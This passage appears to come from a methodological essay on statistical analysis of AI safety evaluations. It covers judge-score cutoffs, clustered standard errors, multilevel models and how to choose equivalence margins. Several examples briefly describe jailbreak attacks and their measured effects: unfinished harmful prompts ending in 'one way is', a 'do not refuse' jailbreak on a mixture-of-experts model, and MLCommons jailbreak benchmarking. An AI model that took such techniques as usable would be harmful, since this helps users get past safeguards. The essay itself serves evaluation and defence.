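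Another argument for cutoffs is that judge scores are ordinal. They rank responses, but the steps between grades may be unequal, and averaging treats them as equal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges that rate the quality of answers. The judges' scores bunched near the top of the scale, often above 8 out of 10 for good answers and only slightly lower for worse ones. The scores also changed when the same judge scored the same answer again. Harm scores usually bunch near the bottom, but their grades are probably just as unevenly spaced.

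A cutoff can preserve more statistical power than the full scale if the scale is much more reliable at one end. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, a study of how psychiatrists rate patients' response to lithium, shows this with simulated data. When reliability was the same at both ends, the full scores had more power. Bloom's judge seems to be reliable at both ends and less so in the middle, which suggests using three bands rather than two. An evaluator would have to check where each judge is reliable, and the evidence for Bloom's comes from only 40 transcripts.

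A binary decision can be based on graded scores, although people often defend cutoffs on the grounds that decisions are binary. Royston and colleagues accept that doctors need categories such as "treat" and "do not treat", but see no reason to impose them on the analysis. Similarly, a developer either releases a model or doesn't, but can decide using averages, full distributions or anything else, without first sorting every response into safe and unsafe. A cutoff is more natural when software acts on it, for example by blocking each response that scores 7 or more. The flagged rate then measures how often users would have a response blocked.

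### Reporting every cutoff

The simplest way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to report the share of responses that reach each one, as in the table of invented scores. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) does this for an attack that leaves a harmful request unfinished, for example by ending it with "one way is". The paper compares these prompts with the same requests written as complete questions. A judge scored each response's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if its score exceeded the cutoff. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's success rates.

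| Cutoff | Complete | Unfinished | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% | +12.0 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 18.1% | 30.5% | +12.4 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% | +11.2 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| 0.7 | 11.2% | 20.7% | +9.5 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% | +8.3 | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.4% | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't depend on the cutoff because the gap stays at around 10 points. That is fair for cutoffs up to 0.8, although the gap shrinks by about a third while the risk ratio grows. At 0.9 the gap reverses direction, but too few responses scored that high for the reversal to mean much.

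The sweep also shows a problem with their main results, which use a cutoff of 0. Their instructions to the judge define scores from 0 to 0.2 as "No harmful content", so they count some attacks as successful even though the responses were safe by their own scale. With a cutoff of 0.2, the success rates would be 22.5 and 35.6 percent instead of 26.4 and 38.4. The conclusion is the same, but evaluators could avoid this problem by taking the cutoff from the judge's instructions before they see any results.

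Readers who don't want nine numbers per model can get most of the benefit from a few. Altman and Royston say that using four or five groups instead of a continuous variable can lose quite little information. An average with one or two rates of severe responses is shorter still, and each measure helps cover the other's main weakness. For the invented models, this would mean reporting the difference of −0.20 next to the counts at cutoffs of 7 (10 against 6) and 8 (6 against 0). This would leave out the increase at a cutoff of 6, which is a good reason to put the full table in an appendix.

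### Models for ordered grades

An evaluator who wants a single estimate from ordered grades can use a cumulative-logit model, also called a proportional-odds model. For each cutoff k, it sets

log[Pr(score ≥ k) / Pr(score < k)] = aₖ + bx,

where x is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The aₖ describe how often the old model reaches each grade, so the grades can be any distance apart. The b describes the difference between the models, and e raised to the power b is an odds ratio that applies at every cutoff. Because it uses all the cutoffs at once, the estimate is usually more precise than one from a single flagged rate.

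The model assumes that the odds ratio is about the same at every cutoff. This is nearly true in the data from Kim and colleagues, where the odds ratio stays between 1.7 and 2.2 at every cutoff they tried up to 0.8, even though the risk ratio and the difference in points both change.

In the invented data, the odds ratio is not the same at every cutoff, as the model assumes. It is 0.53 at a cutoff of 2, 1.56 at 6 and 0.59 at 7. Fitting the model anyway, and treating the two sets of responses as unrelated, gives a common odds ratio of roughly 0.65, with an interval from about 0.45 to 0.93. This estimate mostly reflects the many responses that scored 1 instead of 2, but it could be mistaken for a clear improvement at every grade. Analysts should check the separate odds ratios first. If they differ, more flexible versions of the model let the odds ratio vary between cutoffs, but they give wider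 intervals.

Tests based on ranks have the same weakness. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) had a judge rate responses to attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the ratings were ordinal and not normally distributed, they compared them with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only their order. For the invented data, this test gives a p-value of about 0.02, against 0.08 for the paired difference in averages. Cliff's delta, which uses the same rank comparisons, is −0.13. Neither figure shows whether the improvement was among harmless or dangerous responses.

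### A biology trial analyzed both ways

Yes-or-no and graded outcomes gave visibly different results in a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. For eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

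The trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), for a risk ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

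Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent and are weaker evidence than the count suggests. A cumulative-logit model deals with this by using only the last step each person completed in each task. Fitted separately to each task, it gave probabilities of 81 to 96 percent that language models helped people get further.

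These results are consistent with each other, because the interval for the main outcome includes both substantial help and substantial hindrance. The step results provide more information, but they measure progress rather than completion, and a half-finished virus is much less dangerous than a finished one. The group with language models was behind at only one step, the last step of the molecular cloning task. If help with early steps doesn't carry over to the last one, the assumption of a constant odds ratio fails at the step that matters most for misuse. However, people who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time, and the completion rate doesn't count that progress.

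## Why related prompts count for less than their number

The intervals so far for the invented data were calculated as if its 200 prompts were independent. But the evaluator wrote only 40 scenarios and made five versions of each. Suppose that in one scenario an employee asks for help hiding a failed safety inspection. If the new model refuses one version where the old model complied, it will probably refuse the other four too. Those four results add little evidence about how the models differ in other scenarios.

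### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator chose independently, which in the invented data is the prompt family. Ten translations of one question count as one unit, and so do ten prompts made by filling different names into one template. Five responses to the same prompt also count as one unit if the aim is to learn about other prompts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a more extreme example from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. A tester who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone would have to start again without using anything from the first.

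Kaur also gives an example of a report that mixes two units, prompts and responses. In the model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in all. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, one of the four prompts led to harmful responses in about half of its samples, which narrows the range only slightly. Anthropic could have settled the rate by publishing the total number of harmful responses.

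This gap is still common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both its exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave a measure of how alike the related results were.

### The design effect

The loss from related prompts has a simple formula. Suppose every family has m prompts, every paired difference has variance σ², and two differences from the same family have correlation ρ. Differences from separate families are uncorrelated.

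The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each family contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of a family's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the families and dividing by n², where n is the number of prompts, gives the variance of the average difference:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for unrelated prompts, and the part in square brackets is the design effect. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so every prompt counts in full, and m when ρ is 1, so each family counts as a single prompt.

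In the invented data, m is 5 and ρ is 0.25, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25, or 2. The 200 prompts therefore give as much information as 100 unrelated ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 0.113 to 0.160. With only 40 families, the interval should also use a t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.02. The 95 percent interval for the difference becomes −0.52 to +0.12. The p-value rises from 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, to 0.22, which is fairly weak evidence that the models differ at all.

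Even a small correlation matters when families are large. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which makes the effective sample about 70 percent smaller than the number of prompts. Writing more versions of the same scenarios helps only up to a limit. As m grows, the effective number of prompts approaches the number of families divided by ρ, which for the invented data is 40/0.25, or 160.

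The evaluator has to estimate ρ from the data, and the estimate is rough. With 40 families of five prompts, an observed value of 0.25 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.4, which give design effects from about 1.4 to 2.6. Each measure also has its own ρ, so the value for average scores doesn't apply to flagged rates.

### What pairing saves

Pairing, by contrast, reduces the standard error from 0.173 to 0.113, a 57 percent cut in variance. Without pairing, each model would need about 470 prompts to reach the same standard error.

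According to Miller, pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the models' scores, divided by n. When both models' scores vary equally, the proportion saved is simply the correlation between them. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of one third at a correlation of 0.5, but this is an arithmetic slip, because the formula gives one half.)

Families also affect paired and unpaired comparisons differently. Suppose each model's own scores have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.4, higher than the 0.25 for the differences. That would be typical, because a scenario that raises both models' scores by the same amount drops out of the difference. The four possible standard errors are then:

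| | Ignoring families | Accounting for families |
|---|---|---|
| From two separate averages | 0.173 | 0.279 |
| From paired differences | 0.113 | 0.160 |

For the invented data, the correct figure is 0.160. An analyst who ignores both pairing and families would get 0.173, which is close only because the two mistakes happen to offset each other. Accounting for pairing but not families gives the most overconfident of the four answers.

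### Clustered standard errors

Miller brought clustered standard errors, which social scientists had long used, to language model evaluations in 2024. For paired differences the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²],

where d_ic is the difference for prompt i in family c and d̄ is the average of all the differences. The analyst adds up how far the differences in one family lie from the overall average and squares the total. After doing this for every family, the analyst adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Unrelated differences partly cancel within a family, while related ones pile up on one side and give a large total. In the invented data the squared totals average 25.6, against 12.8 for unrelated prompts, and √(40 × 25.6)/200 is 0.160.

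The formula doesn't need a value for ρ, and it works when families differ in size. When families are all the same size, a simpler method gives essentially the same answer. The analyst averages the five differences in each family and treats the 40 averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 1.01, so the standard error is 1.01/√40, which is again 0.160.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each text passage, and MGSM includes the same math questions in ten languages. The last column shows the square of the ratio of the two errors.

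| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The 9,622 DROP questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated questions would have, while RACE-H lost little precision. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on such reading tests were probably too narrow. An evaluator can't tell how large the correction should be from a test's design alone, so Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

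Clustered standard errors require enough families, and the families must be independent of each other. With G families of equal size, Miller's formula understates the variance by a fraction 1/G on average, which hardly matters for 40 families (2.5 percent) but is 20 percent for 5. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) removes this bias, and using the t distribution accounts for the noise in the variance estimate, but neither can make up for having too few scenarios. If the 200 prompts had come from 10 scenarios with 20 versions each, and ρ were still 0.25, the interval would run from −0.81 to +0.41.

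The calculation also misses any relationship that the evaluator hasn't labelled, and none of the methods in this section can fix that. For example, if one language model wrote all 40 scenarios, it may have reused the same few plots, which would leave fewer than 40 independent scenarios.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new data sets from the existing one. For the invented data, a computer would draw 40 families at random with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep all five prompts and both models' scores for each family drawn, then calculate the average difference between the models. After repeating this several thousand times, the middle 95 percent of the results would form the interval. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI agents, does this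 with 5,000 draws of whole tasks, keeping the matched runs of each task together.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages, where the standard error formula is enough. Bootstrapping is more useful for measures such as Cliff's delta or a ratio of flagged rates, whose clustered standard error formulas are awkward.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that, in tests of agents that operate computers, resampling only individual runs makes confidence intervals far too narrow because it leaves out how much scenarios differ in difficulty. The paper recommends a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios first, then settings within each scenario, and then runs.

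*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical bootstrap as the more conservative choice, but it seems too conservative for a plain average. Family averages already vary partly because each family contains only a few prompts, so drawing prompts again within each family counts that variation twice. In the invented data, this would raise the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.18. Ignoring the families would cause a much larger error, and an evaluator who prefers a cautious estimate could accept the higher figure.

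The cluster bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of families, particularly for rare results. If the new model's six flagged responses all came from two families, about 13 percent of draws would include neither family and give the new model a flagged rate of zero. If a model had no flagged responses, every draw would give zero and the interval would have no width, which understates the uncertainty.

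### Multilevel models

A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed model, describes each source of variation explicitly. For the invented data, the judge score y for prompt p in family f could be

y = μ + βx + u_f + v_fp + w_f x + e,

where x is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The terms are:

- μ, the old model's average score
- β, the average difference between the models
- u_f, how far family f raises or lowers both models' scores
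- v_fp, how far prompt p differs from the rest of its family, for both models
- w_f, how far the difference between the models in family f departs from β
- e, everything else, including randomness in the response and the judge

The analyst usually assumes that u, v, w and e each follow a normal distribution around zero, and estimates how widely each one varies. Subtracting the old model's score from the new one's on the same prompt leaves

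d = β + w_f + (e_new − e_old).

Pairing has removed the terms u and v. The term w_f remains, and because all five prompts in a family share it, their differences are correlated. In the invented data, the variance of 2.56 consists of 0.64 from w and 1.92 from the two e terms, so the intra-cluster correlation is 0.64/2.56, or 0.25. The variance of the estimate of β is 0.64/40 + 1.92/200, or 0.0256, which again gives a standard error of 0.160.

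Analysts can easily include u_f and forget w_f. The analysis then appears to account for families, but the standard error of β is still about 0.113.

So far, this method takes more work to reach the same answer, but it is useful when someone wants to know about particular families. Five prompts are too few to estimate a family's difference well, so the statistical model combines the family's own average with the overall average, which is called partial pooling. The weight on the family's own average is 0.64/(0.64 + 1.92/5), or 0.625. If the new model scored 2.0 points lower in a family, the estimated difference for that family would be about −1.3.

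The estimated variation between families can be more informative than the average. A variance of 0.64 means that the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 around an average of −0.20. If they are normally distributed, the new model is worse than the old one in about 40 percent of scenarios. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)* cites an agent benchmark in which some models led the overall ranking but none was consistently ahead across all scenarios. A safety team would probably want to look at the worst families before relying on the average.

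### Evidence on how the methods perform

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute provide software for fitting multilevel models to AI evaluations. Their approach is Bayesian, so the analyst must also choose priors. They argue that simpler methods become unreliable with fewer than about 20 to 30 data points per group, which is increasingly common because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

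Their comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o used four tests of coding and reasoning, with between 257 and 3,498 questions each. The multilevel model found similar differences to ordinary t-tests, as expected with this much data. However, it treated the questions within each test as independent, even though groups of questions in one test, RACE-H, share a passage. It also did not pair the two AI models' answers to the same question.

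In another of their examples, which is closer to a behavioral test, they ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. The AI models usually solved a task on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, fit these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Behavioral tests probably need a beta-binomial model too, since some scenarios in Bloom almost always produce the behavior and others almost never do.

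In 2026, the institute's researchers compared four methods in *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. Naive intervals and a bootstrap of single items ignored the grouping and gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see differences between models where there were none. A cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, multilevel Bayesian models gave estimates of reasoning's benefit that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

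This supports using multilevel models when data are scarce, but a strong prior can keep an estimate stable even when it is wrong, and the researchers were testing their own software. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more mixed assessment. Multilevel models can represent correlations between tasks that the paper's bootstrap misses, but priors can be difficult to choose and the models take more computation to fit.

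The US standards agency, NIST, has also endorsed the approach. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied generalized linear mixed models, which are multilevel models adapted to outcomes such as right or wrong, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of performance on new questions were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. NIST notes that the extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data.

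Having few families is a problem for multilevel models too. With five families, the data contain very little information about how widely w varies. A Bayesian estimate then depends heavily on the prior, and other fitting methods often estimate the variation as exactly zero, which gives the naive standard error again. For a comparison like the invented one, with 40 equal families and a single average to estimate, the clustered standard error is probably the best choice because it is simple and easy for others to check.

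### What repeated runs can and cannot show

Evaluators often repeat a test and draw error bars from the variation between runs. In the published results for Bloom, each error bar is the standard deviation of the flagged rate across three repetitions of a 100-transcript suite. Readers can easily mistake such bars for confidence intervals.

Suppose 10 of 100 scenarios always produce a behavior and the other 90 never do. Three repetitions with the same scenarios would each give a rate of 10 percent, so an error bar based on the variation between repetitions would have zero length. But 10 out of 100 independent scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 percent. The repetitions show that the model behaves consistently in these scenarios, but they don't show how it would behave in others.

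Anthropic says that Bloom writes different scenarios on each run, but doesn't say whether the three repetitions used different scenarios. If they did, the error bars would reflect some of the variation between scenarios, but only among those Bloom writes from the same starting description. The bars would also be too short to serve as 95 percent intervals, which for the average of three independent runs extend about 2.5 standard deviations either way. A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is also very uncertain.

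Repeats are most useful for finding the source of variation. In the benchmark data that NIST analyzed, language models averaged about 83 percent on both word problems about tables and logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same problem but more from one problem to another. More repeats would therefore help relatively more with the logic problems, and more questions with the table problems.

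For the invented data, suppose repeats showed that 40 percent of the variance of the paired differences, or 1.02 of the 2.56, came from randomness in the responses and the judge. The evaluator could then work out what a larger test would achieve:

| Scenarios | Prompts per scenario | Responses per prompt | Responses per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 200 | 0.160 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.113 |
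| 40 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.147 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.134 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.072 |

Collecting five responses to every prompt would multiply the cost of running the test by five and reduce the standard error by only 8 percent. Writing 200 scenarios with one prompt each would reduce it much more, with no extra responses. A few variants per scenario can still be worthwhile, because they take less work to write than good scenarios and show whether a result depends on wording.

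### Results for this test and for new prompts

The same variance split gives three different intervals for the invented difference of −0.20, depending on what the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

| Conclusion about | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts | 0.072 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| New prompts from the same 40 scenarios | 0.098 | −0.39 to −0.01 |
| New prompts from new scenarios | 0.160 | −0.52 to +0.12 |

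On these 200 prompts, the new model is clearly better, and the only uncertainty comes from the responses and the judging. An interval that covers only this uncertainty is the right one for a developer who reruns a fixed set of prompts to check whether an update changed anything. NIST shows that the usual standard error formula gives intervals that are too wide for this purpose, because it includes variation between questions even though the evaluator isn't generalizing beyond them.

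The usual formula gives 0.113 here, which is too large for the fixed test and for new versions of the same scenarios, and too small for new scenarios. A developer who wants to call the new model safer needs the last row, where the interval still includes zero.

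## How large a difference in safety has to be to matter

The interval for new scenarios, −0.52 to +0.12, is consistent with an improvement of half a point or a slight deterioration. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much half a point on the judge's scale matters, so the evaluator needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Researchers also call it the smallest effect size of interest.

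A margin must be in the same units as the comparison. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in experiments, bases the margin on the intended use and states it on the outcome's original scale. In a behavioral test, the margin also applies only to the judge and set of prompts it was chosen for. If the evaluator added 200 harmless prompts on which both invented models always scored 1, the difference between them would shrink from −0.20 to −0.10, although the models hadn't changed. A margin of 0.3 would then allow twice as large a difference on the original prompts.

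### Choosing the margin before seeing the data

The standard test for a negligible difference checks whether a 90 percent interval fits inside the margin. For the invented data, that interval runs from −0.47 to +0.07. Margins of 0.4 and 0.5 would both look reasonable in a paper, but the models count as practically the same only with a margin of 0.5, so a researcher could choose the margin that gives the result they want.

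An equivalence test normally limits the chance of wrongly calling a difference negligible to 5 percent, but choosing the margin to fit the results removes that guarantee. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to the chosen margin. The test can therefore have a precise error rate even when nobody can justify the margin.

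*PRISM* (2026), a study of steering tool-using models by changing their internal activations, used a margin of ±7 percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five intervals fit inside it, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had established that 7 points was negligible.

Recording a margin in advance takes little effort. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested a way to run language models faster without weakening their refusals. They disclose that they set their main margin only after two models had run. For a later test on 889 new requests, they fixed the whole analysis before generating any responses and gave a cryptographic fingerprint of the script, so anyone with the script can check that it hasn't changed.

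### Expected harm

The most direct way to justify a margin is to estimate how much harm a difference would cause:

expected additional harm = change in rate × number of relevant conversations × average harm per response.

Suppose the rate of a harmful behavior rises by 0.1 percentage points, or one more harmful response per 1,000 relevant conversations. The figures below are invented.

| | Overpraising weak writing | Encouraging self-harm |
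|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations per month | 10 million | 1 million |
| Additional harmful responses | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average harm per response | $1 of wasted time | 1 in 1,000 chance of a death |
| Expected harm per month | $10,000 | One death |

Hardly anyone would delay a release over the outcome in the first column, but the outcome in the second would be a disaster. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the same 0.1-point difference would cause over 1,000 times as much harm in the second case, even with a tenth as many conversations.

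To get a margin, the evaluator divides the largest acceptable harm by the product of the number of conversations and the harm per failing response. A developer willing to accept $100,000 of wasted time per month could use a margin of 1 percentage point for overpraise. If it would accept at most one additional death in ten years, its margin for self-harm would be about 8 responses per million conversations. Counting failures on a few hundred prompts could not show that two models differ by less than that.

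The main problem with this method is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody knows whether one such response in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand leads to a death, so the margin is uncertain by the same factor of 100. The rate on a test also differs from the rate in use, because evaluators choose prompts likely to bring out the behavior. The calculation is still worth doing, because an error by a factor of 100 in either column would not reverse the comparison between them, and critics can replace any figure they disagree with.

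### A difference that would change the release decision

A margin can also come from the decision the test is meant to inform. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) calls an effect practically significant when it is large enough to justify a real-world change. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) give the example of a school district testing a reading app. Before the study, the district decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the license fees and teachers' time.

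A release committee could do the same by agreeing, before the test, that a rise of 0.5 judge points would delay the release for more safety training. This is easier than estimating deaths, and it ties the margin to a decision.

However, the people who decide about a release usually gain from it, while users bear much of the harm. A margin based on their decisions measures what the developer is willing to tolerate, and a developer who would release the model whatever its score has an infinitely wide margin. Release decisions also depend on many results at once, so a committee may not know what it would do about one of them. It would help if people who don't gain from the release set the margin, or at least if the developer published in advance both the margin and what would happen if the model exceeded it.

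### Precedents from medicine

Medical regulators have used margins for decades. Before approving a generic drug, the US Food and Drug Administration usually requires evidence that the body absorbs about as much of it as of the original. The 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts has to lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits reflect a judgment that a 20 percent difference doesn't matter clinically for most drugs. The upper limit is 125 percent because 1/0.8 is 1.25, so the result is the same whichever drug's amount is divided by the other's. European regulators narrow the limits to about 90 to 111 percent for drugs whose effective dose is close to a toxic one.

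For AI evaluators, the practice of narrowing the limits where mistakes are dangerous is more worth copying than the 80 to 125 percent range itself. That range would allow a flagged rate of 5 percent to become anything from 4 to 6.25 percent. Pharmacologists know roughly how a drug's effects depend on its level in the blood, but nobody has established how a 25 percent rise in flagged responses affects users.

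A better approach comes from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. Researchers first estimate how much the existing treatment helps, usually from older trials against a placebo. They then choose a margin that preserves part of that benefit, often half. If the existing drug cuts deaths from 10 to 6 percent, preserving half of that benefit gives a margin of 2 percentage points.

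For AI models, the equivalent of a placebo is a version without safety training. Suppose that such a version of the old model averaged 5.30 on the invented test, compared with 2.30 for the released one. Safety training would then have lowered the average by 3.0 points. If the new model had to keep half of that benefit, the margin would be 1.5 points and it could pass with an average of 3.8, which seems far too lenient. If it had to keep 90 percent, the margin would be 0.3 points. Someone still has to defend the percentage, but outsiders can understand and debate the claim that the new model keeps at least 90 percent of the benefit of safety training.

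This method may work better for AI than for medicine. Doctors often can't ethically give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists, so they have to assume the benefit in old trials still applies. A developer that has a model without safety training can run it on the same prompts as the other two.

Safety can decline gradually if each new model only has to be non-inferior to the one before it. Medical researchers call this kind of decline biocreep. If each of five successive models is 0.29 points worse than the one before, each could pass a large enough test with a margin of 0.3 points, but the fifth would be 1.45 points worse than the original model. Comparing every new model with a fixed reference, or with the safest earlier model, prevents this.

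### Grading bands

Some benchmarks already have thresholds for what counts as a notable difference. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models on its AILuminate safety benchmark by comparing how often their responses break its safety standard with how often a reference system's responses do.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
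| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) still used these bands, applying them to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but it used a different reference system. The original reference system combined the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The new one is the second-safest of three models with up to 31 billion parameters.

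The bands can serve as a ready-made margin. If the old invented model were the reference, the new model's ratio of 0.60 would earn a grade of Good, so "40 percent fewer harmful responses" would not be enough for a higher one. Maple and colleagues use the bands this way. They discovered that one of the tested models had also helped generate one of the attacks, which might have put that model at a disadvantage. They kept it in the results partly because leaving out the attack would not have changed its grade.

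The bands don't account for how common the harm is. A model at 14.9 percent gets a Good if the reference rate is 10 percent, but a model at 0.31 percent gets only a Fair if the reference rate is 0.2 percent, although it is just 0.11 percentage points worse than the reference. The grades also depend on which small models are available. MLCommons warns that a Good means the risk is as low as or lower than that of the reference, not that there is no risk. The bands are a reasonable way to show buyers which of many models are unusually good or bad, but they are of little help in deciding whether a developer should worry about a change from one model to the next.

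### Conventions

The weakest justification for a margin is that other people use it. For the invented data, Cohen's threshold for a small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, would give a margin of 0.35 points. Another common rule, half a standard deviation, would give 0.87. Including the 200 additional harmless prompts would make the scores less spread out and reduce the first margin to 0.27, even though the amount of harm people consider acceptable had not changed.

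A convention can also make an arbitrary margin look strict. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares people's ratings of two AI systems that adjust sound, on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses a margin of ±0.25 points and calls this conservative because the conventional margin of half a standard deviation would be 0.44. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent, but they would not have with a margin of ±0.2. The paper shows that 0.25 is stricter than the convention, but it doesn't show that listeners wouldn't care about a difference of that size.

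Patra and Jha also use a margin of 0.2 standard deviations in their example, but they derive it from the cost of the app. The same margin can be well or badly justified, depending on how it was chosen.

### What rerunning the same model can show

Evaluators can measure how much a score varies across tests of the same model. This noise floor helps them judge which differences the test can detect, but it doesn't establish which differences are large enough to matter.

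Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied models that send each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks. Running fewer experts makes these models faster but can make them more likely to answer harmful requests. On Qwen1.5-MoE, under a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, running three experts instead of the usual four raised the share of harmful responses by 18.4 percentage points. The researchers wanted to know how much of a change like this could be noise.

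One study reran seven unchanged models four times each, with the prompts in a different order. It used 472 harmful requests in three versions, one plain and two with jailbreaks, which gave 84 comparisons. The models always chose the most likely next token, but their outputs could still vary because graphics chips don't process batches of requests in an exactly repeatable way. Responses to up to 12.5 percent of prompts changed between safe and harmful in a rerun. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the largest net change was 2.75 percentage points. It was 3.39 points with a second judge and 3.60 on a model added later. Four of the 84 comparisons were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

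The 18.4-point rise is therefore clearly not rerun noise, but the paper's margin of ±3 points is about the same size as the largest changes between reruns. A 3-point rise on 472 requests means about 14 more harmful responses. That may be tolerable if the responses explain how to post fake bad reviews of a rival bar, one of the requests in the test, but not if they explain how to make nerve gas. The rerun noise from the graphics chips would be the same in both cases.

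The noise floor also depends on how much testing the evaluator's budget allows, which has no effect on how much harm users suffer. Averaging over more prompts or repeated runs reduces the noise, while doing more reruns makes the largest observed change more likely to be extreme.

Researchers sometimes base the equivalence margin on how small a difference their test can detect. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which develops tests for comparing whole distributions, proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect that the test can detect with a chosen probability. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* says that traditional testing uses the minimum detectable effect as the smallest effect that people care about. An evaluator with 20 prompts would then treat much larger differences as negligible than one with 2,000. That may be acceptable when nobody can say how large a difference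 matters, but in safety testing it rewards weak tests with a wider margin.

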